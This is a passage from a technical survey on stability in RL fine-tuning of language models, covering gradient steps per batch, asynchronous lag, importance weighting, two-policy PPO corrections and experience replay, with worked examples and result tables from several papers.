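Their explanation concerns responses that the policy already considers very likely. If a token's probability $p$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

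$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For a change of 0.005, this gives 0.00005 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.00126 at 0.99, which is 25 times as much. Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) therefore skips any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above 0.86. It needs no stored probabilities, so it also works with one step per batch, and it remained stable for all 800 batches. Skipping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 batches, so the benefit must come from which responses LGPO skips rather than how many.

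This result appears to contradict the 74-run record, where none of the 25 runs with one step on 1,024 responses failed. The final recipe in *Unlocking the Critic* has the same batch size, the same learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty. But its main comparison runs lasted no more than 378 batches, so a late collapse might not have had time to appear. The run that produced its critic is more informative because it took one step per batch for at least 800 batches, the first 500 of them with 512 responses each, and stayed usable throughout. That run used PPO with a critic and an answer checker, while the collapsed runs used GRPO. It shows that single-step training doesn't always collapse late, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

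### Why the studies disagree

Run length explains part of the disagreement. Hou stopped after 80 batches, before most of the failures in the other studies would have appeared. In RLEP, the setting with more steps looked better early on and worse later. But short runs can't explain the results of Kumar and colleagues, who took 80 steps on each of 500 batches. Both their method and an ordinary PPO baseline with the same number of steps completed training with three seeds at each model size. These twelve published runs show that 80 steps can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often training fails, because the paper mentions other runs that failed during development.

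The learning rate matters too, because a policy can move too far in a single step. In Hou's single-step runs, tripling the learning rate to 0.00003 raised accuracy to 47.8 percent by batch 30, but accuracy then fell to 37.2 percent by batch 80. The 32-step runs without clipping stayed above 46 percent, even though they should have done worse by the rough calculation, in which 32 minibatches move the policy 5.7 times as far as one step on the full batch. Many short steps therefore seem safer than one long step, probably because the program recomputes the gradient after each short step.

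None of these comparisons lowered the learning rate to compensate for extra steps, so some of the harm may come from moving the policy too far on each batch, which a lower rate could fix. But differences in the learning rate can't explain the whole pattern, because Kumar and colleagues took 80 steps per batch at a rate of 0.000001, the same rate at which Zhang, Kim and colleagues saw single-step training collapse.

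Noise from small minibatches fits the results in RLEP and some of those in the 74-run record. It doesn't fit Mistral's comparison, which kept minibatch size the same, or Hou's runs, where minibatches of only eight responses did no measurable harm. Noise probably makes other problems worse, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 is neither necessary for stability nor enough to guarantee it. Three studies that found harm from extra steps (*Unlocking the Critic*, *Magistral* and RLEP) trained without a penalty, while Kumar and colleagues used a weight of 0.001. But Zhang, Kim and colleagues took 16 steps per batch with no penalty and saw no collapse. Li, Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 with GRPO and four steps per batch, and training crashed in three of their five combinations of task and model.

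A stronger KL penalty may work better. Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested an objective without ratios or clipping, and training collapsed after 120 to 180 batches unless they added a strong KL term. The RLHF setups compared earlier took between 4 and 64 steps per batch with learned reward models, so taking several steps can work with such models. The setups differ in too many other ways to show which number is best.

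The quality of the advantages may matter as much as the number of steps. Li, Zhou and colleagues took four steps per batch with both GRPO and PPO, and PPO completed training in all five combinations, including the three where GRPO crashed. They blame GRPO's advantages, which are noisy and the same for every turn of a long interaction. Kumar and colleagues trained their critic for about 2,000 steps before PPO began, and without this their 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on one benchmark. When the advantages are wrong, extra steps push the policy further in the wrong direction. In RLHF, extra steps would also reinforce the reward model's errors, although none of the step-count experiments discussed here used a reward model trained on human preferences.

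### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful experiment would vary minibatch size, data age and response reuse separately, and five settings are enough to do this. The last column assumes that each run trains on 409,600 different responses, so the baseline runs for 800 batches, which leaves time for a late collapse to appear.

| Setting | Batch size | Minibatch size | Epochs | Steps per batch | Gradient steps in the run |
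|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 512 | 512 | 1 | 1 | 800 |
| Small batch | 128 | 128 | 1 | 1 | 3,200 |
| Split batch | 512 | 128 | 1 | 4 | 3,200 |
| Large split batch | 2,048 | 512 | 1 | 4 | 800 |
| Repeated batch | 512 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 3,200 |

Comparing the baseline with the small batch measures the effect of minibatch size, because both always train on new responses. The small batch and the split batch have the same minibatch size and number of gradient steps, so any difference must come from the age of the data. Comparing the baseline with the large split batch also tests the effect of data age, with less noise.

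The large split batch and the repeated batch both take four gradient steps of 512 responses each between rounds of sampling. The split batch uses different responses for each step, while the repeated batch reuses the same 512, so comparing them isolates the effect of reuse. The researchers should compare them after equal numbers of gradient steps as well as equal numbers of responses, since the repeated batch takes four times as many steps for the same number of responses.

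A comparison should test each setting at several learning rates, because a single rate would favor whichever setting it suits. The range of rates at which training succeeds is also worth reporting, since a setting that works at only one rate is hard to use. Every run should compute and normalize advantages over the full batch before dividing it into minibatches, so that changing the minibatch size doesn't also change the normalization.

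Comparing settings requires several seeds for each. Suppose one setting fails on four of five seeds and another fails on one of five. If both were equally prone to failure, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would still occur about 10 percent of the time. With ten seeds per setting and failures of eight against two, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Testing five settings at three learning rates with ten seeds each takes 150 runs, which is practical only with small models.

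For RLHF, the experiment should use a learned reward model and a separate judge to measure response quality. It should also compare runs without a KL penalty to runs with a penalty weight of 0.05, to show whether the usual penalty makes extra steps safer. If the split batch does worse than the small batch, the engineer should sample more often. If both do equally badly compared with the baseline, larger minibatches or a lower learning rate should help. If only the repeated batch fails, the engineer can keep several minibatches per batch and reduce the epochs to one.

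## Training on responses the current model did not produce

Even the first gradient step on a batch can use off-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy did not produce. This happens when the program generates new responses while it is still training on earlier ones. It also happens, usually to a smaller degree, when the generation software and the training software compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

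### Lag when generation and training overlap

In the simplest setup, training starts only after every response is finished, and the next round of generation starts after the update. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation takes from 70 to more than 90 percent of the time for each update on reasoning tasks. If the two stages have separate GPUs, one set is idle while the other works. In the earlier example with 1,024 responses per batch, collection took 1.9 hours and training took three. Running the stages at the same time on separate hardware would cut the total from 4.9 hours to about three.

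Generating one batch while training on another introduces lag. While the program trains on batch 10, a frozen copy of the policy writes batch 11. By the time training on batch 11 starts, the policy is one update ahead of the copy that wrote it. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a system that works this way, and Gholipour and colleagues report that it has trained models of up to 405 billion parameters. According to *LlamaRL*, one update of lag does negligible harm if the objective corrects for it.

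AReaL, another system that Gholipour and colleagues describe, changes the parameters before responses are finished. It pauses the responses, loads the new parameters and continues, so the beginning and end of a response can come from different versions of the policy. It then has to store each token's probability under the version that generated it.

Papers measure lag in different units, so a lag of eight can mean eight updates or eight gradient steps.

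### Why short responses arrive first

A program that trains on whichever responses finish first gets too many short ones. Suppose the policy starts 512 responses, half needing 500 tokens and half needing 4,000. The first 256 to finish are all short. If the program discards the others, the policy never trains on a long response. Hard problems often need long answers, so the batch probably also contains too few hard problems.

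*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the unfinished responses instead. It requests 512 responses, stops generating when 256 have finished, and resumes the rest at the start of the next update. Short responses are still overrepresented in the first batches, but the long ones enter training later, so the mix of lengths evens out over the run. About 40 percent of the tokens in a typical update come from interrupted responses, and no response was generated by more than five versions of the policy.

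The experiments used GRPO and DAPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with checkable answers. On average, generation was 22.5 percent faster and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 2.1 points higher. Most of the accuracy gain came from two of the 12 comparisons, which improved by 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten improved by an average of 0.4 points. In several of the ordinary runs, responses suddenly grew until they hit the length limit, which may explain the two large differences. The experiments are good evidence that partial responses do little harm at this lag, but weak evidence that they improve the policy.

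A limit on lag can bring the length bias back. If a response takes three updates to write, its first tokens are at least three updates old when it finishes, so a program that discards anything more than two updates old will discard every such response. The training of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Gholipour and colleagues discuss, can instead keep such a response and compute the loss only on its newest part.

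### Different probabilities from the same parameters

Generation and training usually run on different software, because writing one token at a time and computing gradients for whole texts need different optimizations. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

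Lower precision makes these errors larger. Rounding to BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, can change a number by up to about 0.4 percent. FP16 also uses 16 bits but stores more digits, which limits the error to about 0.05 percent, though it covers a smaller range of magnitudes. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16 for its smaller rounding error. Some systems use even lower precision to generate faster, which adds more error. Rounding to FP8, a common 8-bit format, can change a number by up to about 6 percent, and Gholipour and colleagues describe a system that generates with 4-bit parameters. Errors in single numbers partly cancel inside the network, so these percentages don't carry over directly to the token probabilities.

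Dropout, which the summarization example switches off, makes the probabilities differ even within the same software.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding error can lead to a large one. A small network called a router sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. If two experts have router scores of 0.412 and 0.411 and the model uses the higher one, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token through different parameters. One remedy is to record which experts the router chose during generation and use the same ones in training.

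Reducing lag does not remove any of these differences. But the same mathematical correction applies to both problems, because in each case the program has the probability with which it drew each token.

### Importance weighting

PPO needs an average over the responses that the current policy $\pi$ would write. Suppose a different policy $q$ wrote them. If $f(y)$ is the contribution of response $y$ to the gradient, multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

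$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The factor $w$ is the importance weight. Suppose the old policy wrote answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, while the current policy would write each half the time. A batch of ten contains about eight As and two Bs. Each A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the eight As together count as five answers, and so do the two Bs. The method fails for any response that the old policy would never write, because the batch would contain no samples of it to weight.

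For a full response, the weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more likely under the current policy, the weight is

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent less likely under the current model than under the model that produced the response, the product of the probability ratios is about 0.00004. In practice, some tokens are more likely and others less likely, so the differences partly cancel. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1000}$, or about $32s$.

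Effective sample size measures the damage that such uneven weights do. For $n$ responses with weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is $n$. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.4 give 1.4, so the four responses carry little more information than one. In a large batch of 1,000-token responses with normally distributed log weights, the effective share of the batch is $e^{-1000s^2}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the log weight divided by the number of tokens.

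| Typical difference per token | Typical factor over 1,000 tokens | Effective share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 90% |
| 2% | 1.9 | 67% |
| 3% | 2.6 | 41% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 8% |

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients in tests on mathematics, reasoning and tool use. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. It also subtracts from the rewards a baseline that minimizes noise for old data. With both changes, training remained stable at a lag of 128 steps.

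### Ways to limit the weights

Practical methods accept a less accurate correction to avoid extreme weights. If a four-token response has ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 0.5 and 4.0, their product is 2.2.

| Correction | Weights on the four tokens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 | extreme weights on long responses |
| Token-level | 1.0, 1.1, 0.5, 4.0 | ignores the probability of the surrounding text |
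| Truncated at 2 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.5, 2.0 | also undercounts tokens that the old policy rarely wrote |
| Masked above 2 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.5, 0 | learns nothing from those tokens |
| Sequence-level, length-normalized | 1.22, 1.22, 1.22, 1.22 | hides large changes in single tokens |

A token-level weight corrects only for the choice of one token. It ignores how likely the current policy is to write the text before that token, and that an old policy wrote the rest of the response, which affected the reward. Ordinary PPO uses this kind of correction when its ratios compare a token's current probability with its stored one.

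The length-normalized weight is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, it is 1.01, while the full product is about 21,000. It is therefore more a measure of average drift than a true importance weight.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists algorithms that limit importance weights in different ways. CISPO truncates token-level weights. A token with a truncated weight still contributes to the gradient, unlike a clipped token in PPO. GSPO clips length-normalized weights, and M2PO masks the most extreme tokens until the average squared size of the weights in the batch falls below a limit.

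PPO's critic also needs a correction, because the rewards for old responses measure how well an old policy did. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) discusses V-trace, an older method that applies truncated weights to both the critic's targets and the policy's update.

### The two jobs of the old policy

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) separates two purposes of the old policy in the denominator of PPO's ratio. The old policy is used to correct for which policy generated the data, and as a recent reference point so that clipping can limit how fast the policy changes. One policy can serve both purposes when the data is fresh, but when the data is old, the correction still requires the policy that generated the responses, while clipping works best with a recent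 one.

Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 under the policy that generated it, 0.20 under a more recent policy, and 0.22 under the current one. The ratio of the current probability to the generating policy's is 2.2, so clipping removes the gradient even though the policy has barely changed since the recent version. The ratio to the recent policy's probability is 1.1, which is within the usual clipping range, but an objective that uses this ratio does not correct for the generating policy producing the token only half as often as the recent one would.

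Hilton and colleagues use both policies:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{q}\,\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big), \qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the recent policy, which they call the proximal policy. In the example, the factor in front is 2 and $\rho$ is 1.1. The token keeps its gradient and counts twice.

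They tested this on 16 video games by holding data back for a fixed number of rounds before training on it. Each round contained 65,536 steps of play. Using only the recent policy made training very unstable after even a short delay, because the correction was wrong. Using only the policy that generated the data slowed learning at short delays, although its tighter restraint helped when the data was very old. With both policies, performance hardly fell until the data was about eight rounds old.

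The eight rounds can't be used as a limit for language models, which choose from far more actions and often get a single reward for hundreds of them. Separating $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ from $q$ still applies, though. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that AReaL does this because clipping around a very old policy can pull the current one back toward worse behavior. The separation is also useful for numerical mismatch, because the training software can compute $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ in the same way while $q$ remains the probability recorded during generation.

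### A test that changed only the denominator

Zheng and colleagues ran only one test of this kind in their PPO experiments, to check a warning that a large store of past responses destabilizes training. They fixed the old policy in PPO's ratio to the reference model, which they describe as equivalent to an infinite buffer. Training their 7-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model went better than they expected, with fluctuations only in the later stages. Adding a KL penalty made training more stable but lowered the final performance. At first glance, these results seem to show that RLHF tolerates extremely old data.

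The change described was to the ratio, not to the responses, and nothing in the account suggests that the policy trained on old text. If the responses came from the current policy, the correct importance weight was 1, and the change introduced an error instead of correcting one.

Computing the ratio against the reference model also changed what clipping does. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy has reached 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, so a positive advantage no longer has any effect, even on the first step of a new batch. In ordinary PPO, the ratio would start again at 1 and the probability could keep rising. Clipping against the reference model restrains the total distance the policy moves, much as a KL penalty does. This would explain why combining the two made training more stable but the final policy worse. The test provides little evidence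 about how old a response can safely be.

### When recomputed probabilities hide the lag

A similar detail can make clipping inactive. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, using a program to check the answers. Each update took one gradient step on 128 responses. To create lag, Pan copied the current parameters to the generation software only every 64 or 96 updates.

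The training framework, verl, can take the old probabilities in PPO's ratio from the generation software or recompute them with the current policy at the start of each update. In Pan's runs, verl recomputed them. With one gradient step per update, the numerator and denominator were computed with the same parameters, so every ratio was 1 however old the responses were. The clip fraction was zero on every update in all 21 of these runs.

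With the longer interval, the current policy and the one that generated the batch drifted 7 to 9 nats apart per token before the first refresh, so a typical token in the batch was 1,100 to 8,100 times less likely under the current policy. Pan repeated the runs, weighting each token using the probabilities recorded during generation and capping the weight at 2. Each cell below gives the final accuracy for three data orders.

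| Updates between refreshes | No correction (%) | Truncated weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74.3, 77.8, 77.7 | 76.3, 78.5, 80.8 |
| 96 | 11.4, 28.0, 9.9 | 76.4, 78.1, 78.5 |

The correction made little difference with an interval of 64 updates, but with an interval of 96 it prevented a collapse in all three runs. These runs lasted only 100 updates, so with the longer interval the starting model wrote nearly all of the training data. Clipping with the recorded probabilities might also have prevented the collapse, but Pan did not test it.

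The experiment began as a comparison with SAN, a new method that needs no recorded probabilities. SAN at first looked clearly better than truncated weights, partly because a bug gave three supposedly different runs the same data order. A separate training program was meant to use responses 32 updates old, but another bug made it train on the same 48 responses for its first 33 updates. Truncated weights failed completely in all four runs with this second bug. Two runs with the same lag but a new batch for every update reached 68.4 and 67.2 percent, so the failures came from repeating one batch and not from the age of the responses alone.

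A clip fraction of zero is normal for one gradient step on fresh data, but with old data it can mean that the program is comparing the policy with itself. Checking the current probabilities against the recorded ones distinguishes the two cases.

### Pushing low-reward responses too far down

When training on old data collapses, the collapse can start with the responses that scored badly. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated enough responses for 1,024 gradient steps at a time, so a run of 4,096 steps generated responses only four times, including at the start. Their main tests all used mathematics problems with checkable answers.

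With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but stopped improving early, because clipping removed the gradient from more and more tokens. With limits of 0 and 5, the policy learned quickly and then collapsed. The lower limit matters most, because a limit of 0 lets training keep lowering the probability of tokens with negative advantages. Before each collapse, the average probability ratio of these tokens fell sharply.

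Tian and colleagues then looked for the tokens causing the collapse. In low-scoring responses, they marked every token whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Removing only the marked tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the unmarked tokens after them did.

This result occurs because the token-level correction does not account for how likely the current policy is to produce the earlier text. Suppose a marked token has a ratio of 0.0001 and the next token has a ratio of 0.9. Their combined ratio is 0.00009, so the current policy would almost never reach this point in the text. A token-level correction still gives the second token a weight of 0.9, which is 10,000 times too large. The marked token does less harm because its own small ratio shrinks its gradient.

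Their method, μ-GRPO, drops a low-scoring response from a gradient step if any of its tokens has fallen below the threshold. The table compares it with ordinary GRPO, which refreshed every four steps, and with GRPO at the longer interval. Accuracy is an average over five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 steps | GRPO, 1,024 steps | μ-GRPO, 1,024 steps | Hours, GRPO at 4 steps | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
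| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

The method recovers most or all of the accuracy that GRPO loses on old data. Its lead over ordinary GRPO is less certain, because three of the four gains are below one point. Tian and colleagues also report the checkpoint that scored best on the same benchmarks, so the results may not show a decline later in the run.

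In a separate test, generation and training ran at the same time, with a lag of up to 1,024 steps. Accuracy was 47.7 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for GRPO with a lag of up to four steps, and training took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3. Fresh responses still improved accuracy, which fell from 48.0 to 45.7 percent when all the data was generated once, before 4,096 gradient steps.

### Penalizing movement instead of clipping it

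Bai and colleagues keep token-level weights but replace clipping with a KL penalty. The penalty compares the current policy with a recently frozen copy, not with the reference model, so it limits the speed of change without tying the policy to its starting point. For token $t$, the update is

$$w_t\Big(\hat A - \beta\sum_{j\ge t}\operatorname{clip}(\log\rho_j,-c,c)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

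Here $w_t$ compares the current policy with the one that generated the token, and $\rho_j$ compares it with the frozen copy. The sum covers the current token and all later ones, because the choice of a token also affects the penalties that follow. With the default settings of $\beta=0.30$ and $c=0.05$, a token that has become at least 5 percent more likely receives a penalty of 0.015. A hundred such tokens add up to a penalty of 1.5, enough to cancel a typical positive advantage.

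They prove that token-level weights need not change the policy that training settles on. Under the best policy for this penalized objective, reward minus the remaining penalty is the same for every possible continuation, so it does not matter that an old policy wrote the rest of the response. The proof assumes exact averages and unclipped penalties and does not cover advantages divided by their standard deviation, so it supports the design but does not guarantee that the practical version works.

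To test stability, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on math problems with checkable answers. They updated the generating policy every 64 gradient steps and generated in 8-bit precision while training in 16-bit, so the generating policy both lagged behind the trained policy and differed from it numerically. Training with unclipped token-level weights collapsed on the 8B and 32B models. CISPO's truncated weights also failed on those models and on the 1.7B model. Neither GRPO with the two-policy objective nor the new method collapsed. The 8B model reached 50 percent training accuracy after about 200 steps with the new method and about 640 with GRPO.

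Bai and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Pan's, where truncated importance weights were enough. Pan's runs lasted only 100 updates and included a small KL penalty toward the starting model, whereas Bai and colleagues trained for much longer without one. The longer runs suggest that training needs a limit on how fast the policy moves as well as importance weights.

The gains on new problems were smaller. The new method beat GRPO in all seven comparisons with old or reused data, by at most 2.6 points averaged over eight benchmarks. On the 4B model, its lead grew from 1.0 to 2.2 points when the permitted lag rose from 4 to 16 policy versions. With entirely fresh data, the two methods did about equally well.

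Other algorithms avoid the problem by using an objective designed for old data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that one such algorithm matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while using fewer responses.

### Lag with a learned reward model

The most direct evidence for RLHF comes from *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), in which Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues trained policies on responses from earlier versions and compared several algorithms. Online DPO tolerated old data best. In this method, the reward model picks the better of two responses from the policy, and the policy trains on that preference. Larger policies also tolerated more lag than smaller ones.

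When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to follow instructions, overlapping generation and training made the run 40 percent faster with the same final performance. Further changes to save computation reduced quality. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) also tested asynchronous training on preference tuning, among other tasks, but they replaced the usual objective with one designed for off-policy data, so their results don't show how much lag PPO can tolerate.

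Training on these responses may be more stable in RLHF than in long reasoning tasks, partly because RLHF responses can be shorter. If token probabilities typically differ by 5 percent between the two models, full-sequence weights leave an effective sample size of about 88 percent of the actual number of samples for 53-token summaries, compared with 8 percent for 1,000-token responses. But many chat responses are much longer than these summaries and lose most of that advantage.

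According to Gholipour and colleagues, no one has yet published a curve showing how quality falls as lag increases for any type of task. Most systems have published results at only one lag limit, and no two methods have results at the same lag under comparable conditions. For PPO with a learned reward model, a lag of one update with recorded probabilities is therefore a safer starting point than the hundreds of steps that worked in some mathematics experiments.

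## Replaying stored responses

In experience replay, the program stores responses it has already trained on and deliberately mixes some of them into later updates. In asynchronous training, by contrast, old responses are a side effect of keeping the hardware busy.

One reason to replay stored responses is that generating new ones takes a lot of compute. Another is that correct answers to hard prompts are rare. If the policy solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct answer 15 percent of the time. Ordinary PPO trains on a correct answer in one update and then discards it, so the policy may have to find it again by chance when the prompt next comes up.

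PPO is designed for recent data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts PPO and GRPO, which learn from recently generated samples, with algorithms that use a replay buffer, a store of past experience. These algorithms usually learn the value of each action, which they can do with data from any policy. PPO's advantages and clipping limits, however, are both defined relative to the policy that generated the response.

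### How a replay buffer works

Four designs for language models show the main choices of what to replay. All four use GRPO or a close variant, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. RLEP (Zhang and colleagues) replays correct answers from an earlier training run. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replays the policy's own successes from the current run. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) replays single responses with large advantages. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) replays whole groups of responses to a prompt.

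| Design | Replayed per update | How the program chooses | Advantages | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEP | 2 correct answers per prompt, with 16 new ones | at random | recomputed | none |
| ExGRPO | 1 correct answer for half the prompts, with 7 new ones | by pass rate, then low entropy | recomputed | when every attempt succeeds |
| Advantage-prioritized | half as many responses as the new ones with a signal | by size of advantage | frozen | after 10 updates |
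| Headroom-Drift | up to 128 groups, with 256 new ones | by room to improve, with a limit on drift | frozen | oldest first, above 512 groups |

For each response, the program stores the prompt, the tokens, their probabilities when sampled, and the reward or advantage. This takes little memory. ExGRPO's buffer held 202,011 responses in 1.77 gigabytes at the end of its largest run.

The program next decides which groups to admit, leaving out those whose rewards are all equal because they carry no signal. This rule can fail when the reward has several parts. On geometry problems with images, Park and Chang gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, and at first counted any positive reward as a success. As a result, the program rejected groups with both right and wrong answers if every response had earned some reward, and admitted groups with only wrong answers if only some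 were formatted correctly. Counting only rewards of at least 0.9 as successes fixed both problems.

Priority rules decide which stored responses are replayed. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. Yoo and colleagues sample in proportion to the square root of the advantage's size, so the correct response is 2.65 times as likely to be replayed as each wrong one. Park and Chang measure headroom, the room left to change a token's probability in the direction the advantage favors. For a token with probability $p$, headroom is $1-p$ if the advantage is positive and $p$ if it is negative. A token from a correct response has a headroom of 0.7 at a probability of 0.3, but only 0.05 at a probability of 0.95.

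The program then adds the chosen responses to the new ones. Yoo and colleagues also tried drawing the whole batch from a common pool of old and new responses, so old responses can displace new ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 23.5 percent with this method and 26.7 percent without replay.

The denominator of a replayed token's ratio should be the probability stored when the token was sampled, for the same reasons as with lagged data. Zhan and colleagues note that RLEP omits this correction.

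Stored advantages also go out of date. Suppose the program stored the one correct response out of eight, with its advantage of 2.65, and the policy now solves the prompt half the time. A correct response in a new group would have an advantage of 1, so the stored value is 2.65 times too large. RLEP and ExGRPO avoid this by placing the old response in a group with new ones and computing all the advantages together. If seven new responses are wrong and the replayed one is right, the new responses also get nonzero advantages, which they would not have in an all-wrong group.

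Removing stored responses limits how long these errors can grow. An age limit has the same effect at any buffer size, whereas a limit on the number of entries lets responses stay in the buffer longer when fewer groups qualify for storage.

### An update with six minibatches

In Park and Chang's mathematics runs, each batch combines 256 new groups with 128 replayed ones. Each group has 16 responses, so 2,048 of the 6,144 responses, or a third, are old. The program splits the 384 groups into six minibatches of 64, and the replayed groups fill the first two.

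Other orders would use the same data but change how old it is when the optimizer reaches it.

| Order | Replayed groups in each minibatch | Steps taken before training on new groups | Steps taken before training on replayed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed first | 64, 64, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| New first | 0, 0, 0, 0, 64, 64 | 0 to 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Shuffled | about 21 in each | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

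Before the update, the program checks how far the current policy has drifted from the one that generated each stored group. Training on replayed groups first uses them while that check is still accurate, and the four later steps on new data can correct a harmful change caused by the old data. However, the two gradient steps on replayed groups change the parameters, so the policy that trains on the new groups is no longer the one that generated them. Training on new groups first reverses this trade-off, while shuffling gives every step a similar mix of old and new groups. Park and Chang report no comparison of the three orders.

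Replay also raises the number of gradient steps per update from four to six, which can itself change learning. A fair baseline needs 384 new groups split into six minibatches, and the experiments include one. The share of old data can fall during training. For example, if only 40 stored groups pass the drift check, they make up 14 percent of the batch.

### What the designs achieved

The table gives average accuracy with checkable answers. RLEP's figures are the best points in each run.

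| Design | Model | Benchmarks | Without replay (%) | With replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEP | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | AIME 2024 | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| RLEP | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| ExGRPO | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | six in mathematics | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Advantage-prioritized | Qwen3 0.6B | five in mathematics | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Advantage-prioritized | Qwen3 1.7B | five in mathematics | 15.9 | 16.5 |
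| Advantage-prioritized | Qwen3 4B | five in mathematics | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| Headroom-Drift | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | five in mathematics | 33.6 | 35.3 |
| Headroom-Drift | Qwen2.5 3B | seven in search | 32.0 | 35.8 |

Most of the gains from replay are small. Yoo and colleagues ran three seeds per setting. Their 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points with replay, but the standard deviation of the results with replay was larger, at 2.3 points. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.1 points.

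The benefit of carefully selecting what to replay is less clear than the benefit of replay itself. Park and Chang's simplest baseline, which replays the most recent groups, scored 35.5 percent in the search tasks, almost as much as Headroom-Drift. In mathematics, they report an average of 31.2 percent for this baseline, but the five benchmark scores they list for it average 35.5, slightly above Headroom-Drift's 35.3. The methods differ more clearly in variety. Based on the listed scores, the policy trained on recent groups solved 45 percent of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56 percent for Headroom-Drift and 55 percent without replay.

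Zhan and colleagues tested ExGRPO with different shares of replayed prompts. Accuracy was 46.4 percent with a quarter of the prompts replayed, 48.3 percent with half and 44.8 percent with three quarters. Each replayed prompt has one old response and seven new ones, so when half the prompts are replayed, only 1 in 16 responses in the batch is old.

These old responses also have little direct weight. ExGRPO replaces a replayed token's ratio $w$ with $w/(w+0.1)$, whose gradient has a weight of

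$$\frac{0.1\,w}{(w+0.1)^2}.$$

At a ratio of 1, the weight is 0.083, so a replayed token counts about a twelfth as much as a new token with the same advantage. At a ratio of 0.1, the weight is 0.25, which favors tokens that the policy has become less likely to write. Without this function, accuracy fell to 41.2 percent, lower than without replay, and entropy dropped sharply early in training.

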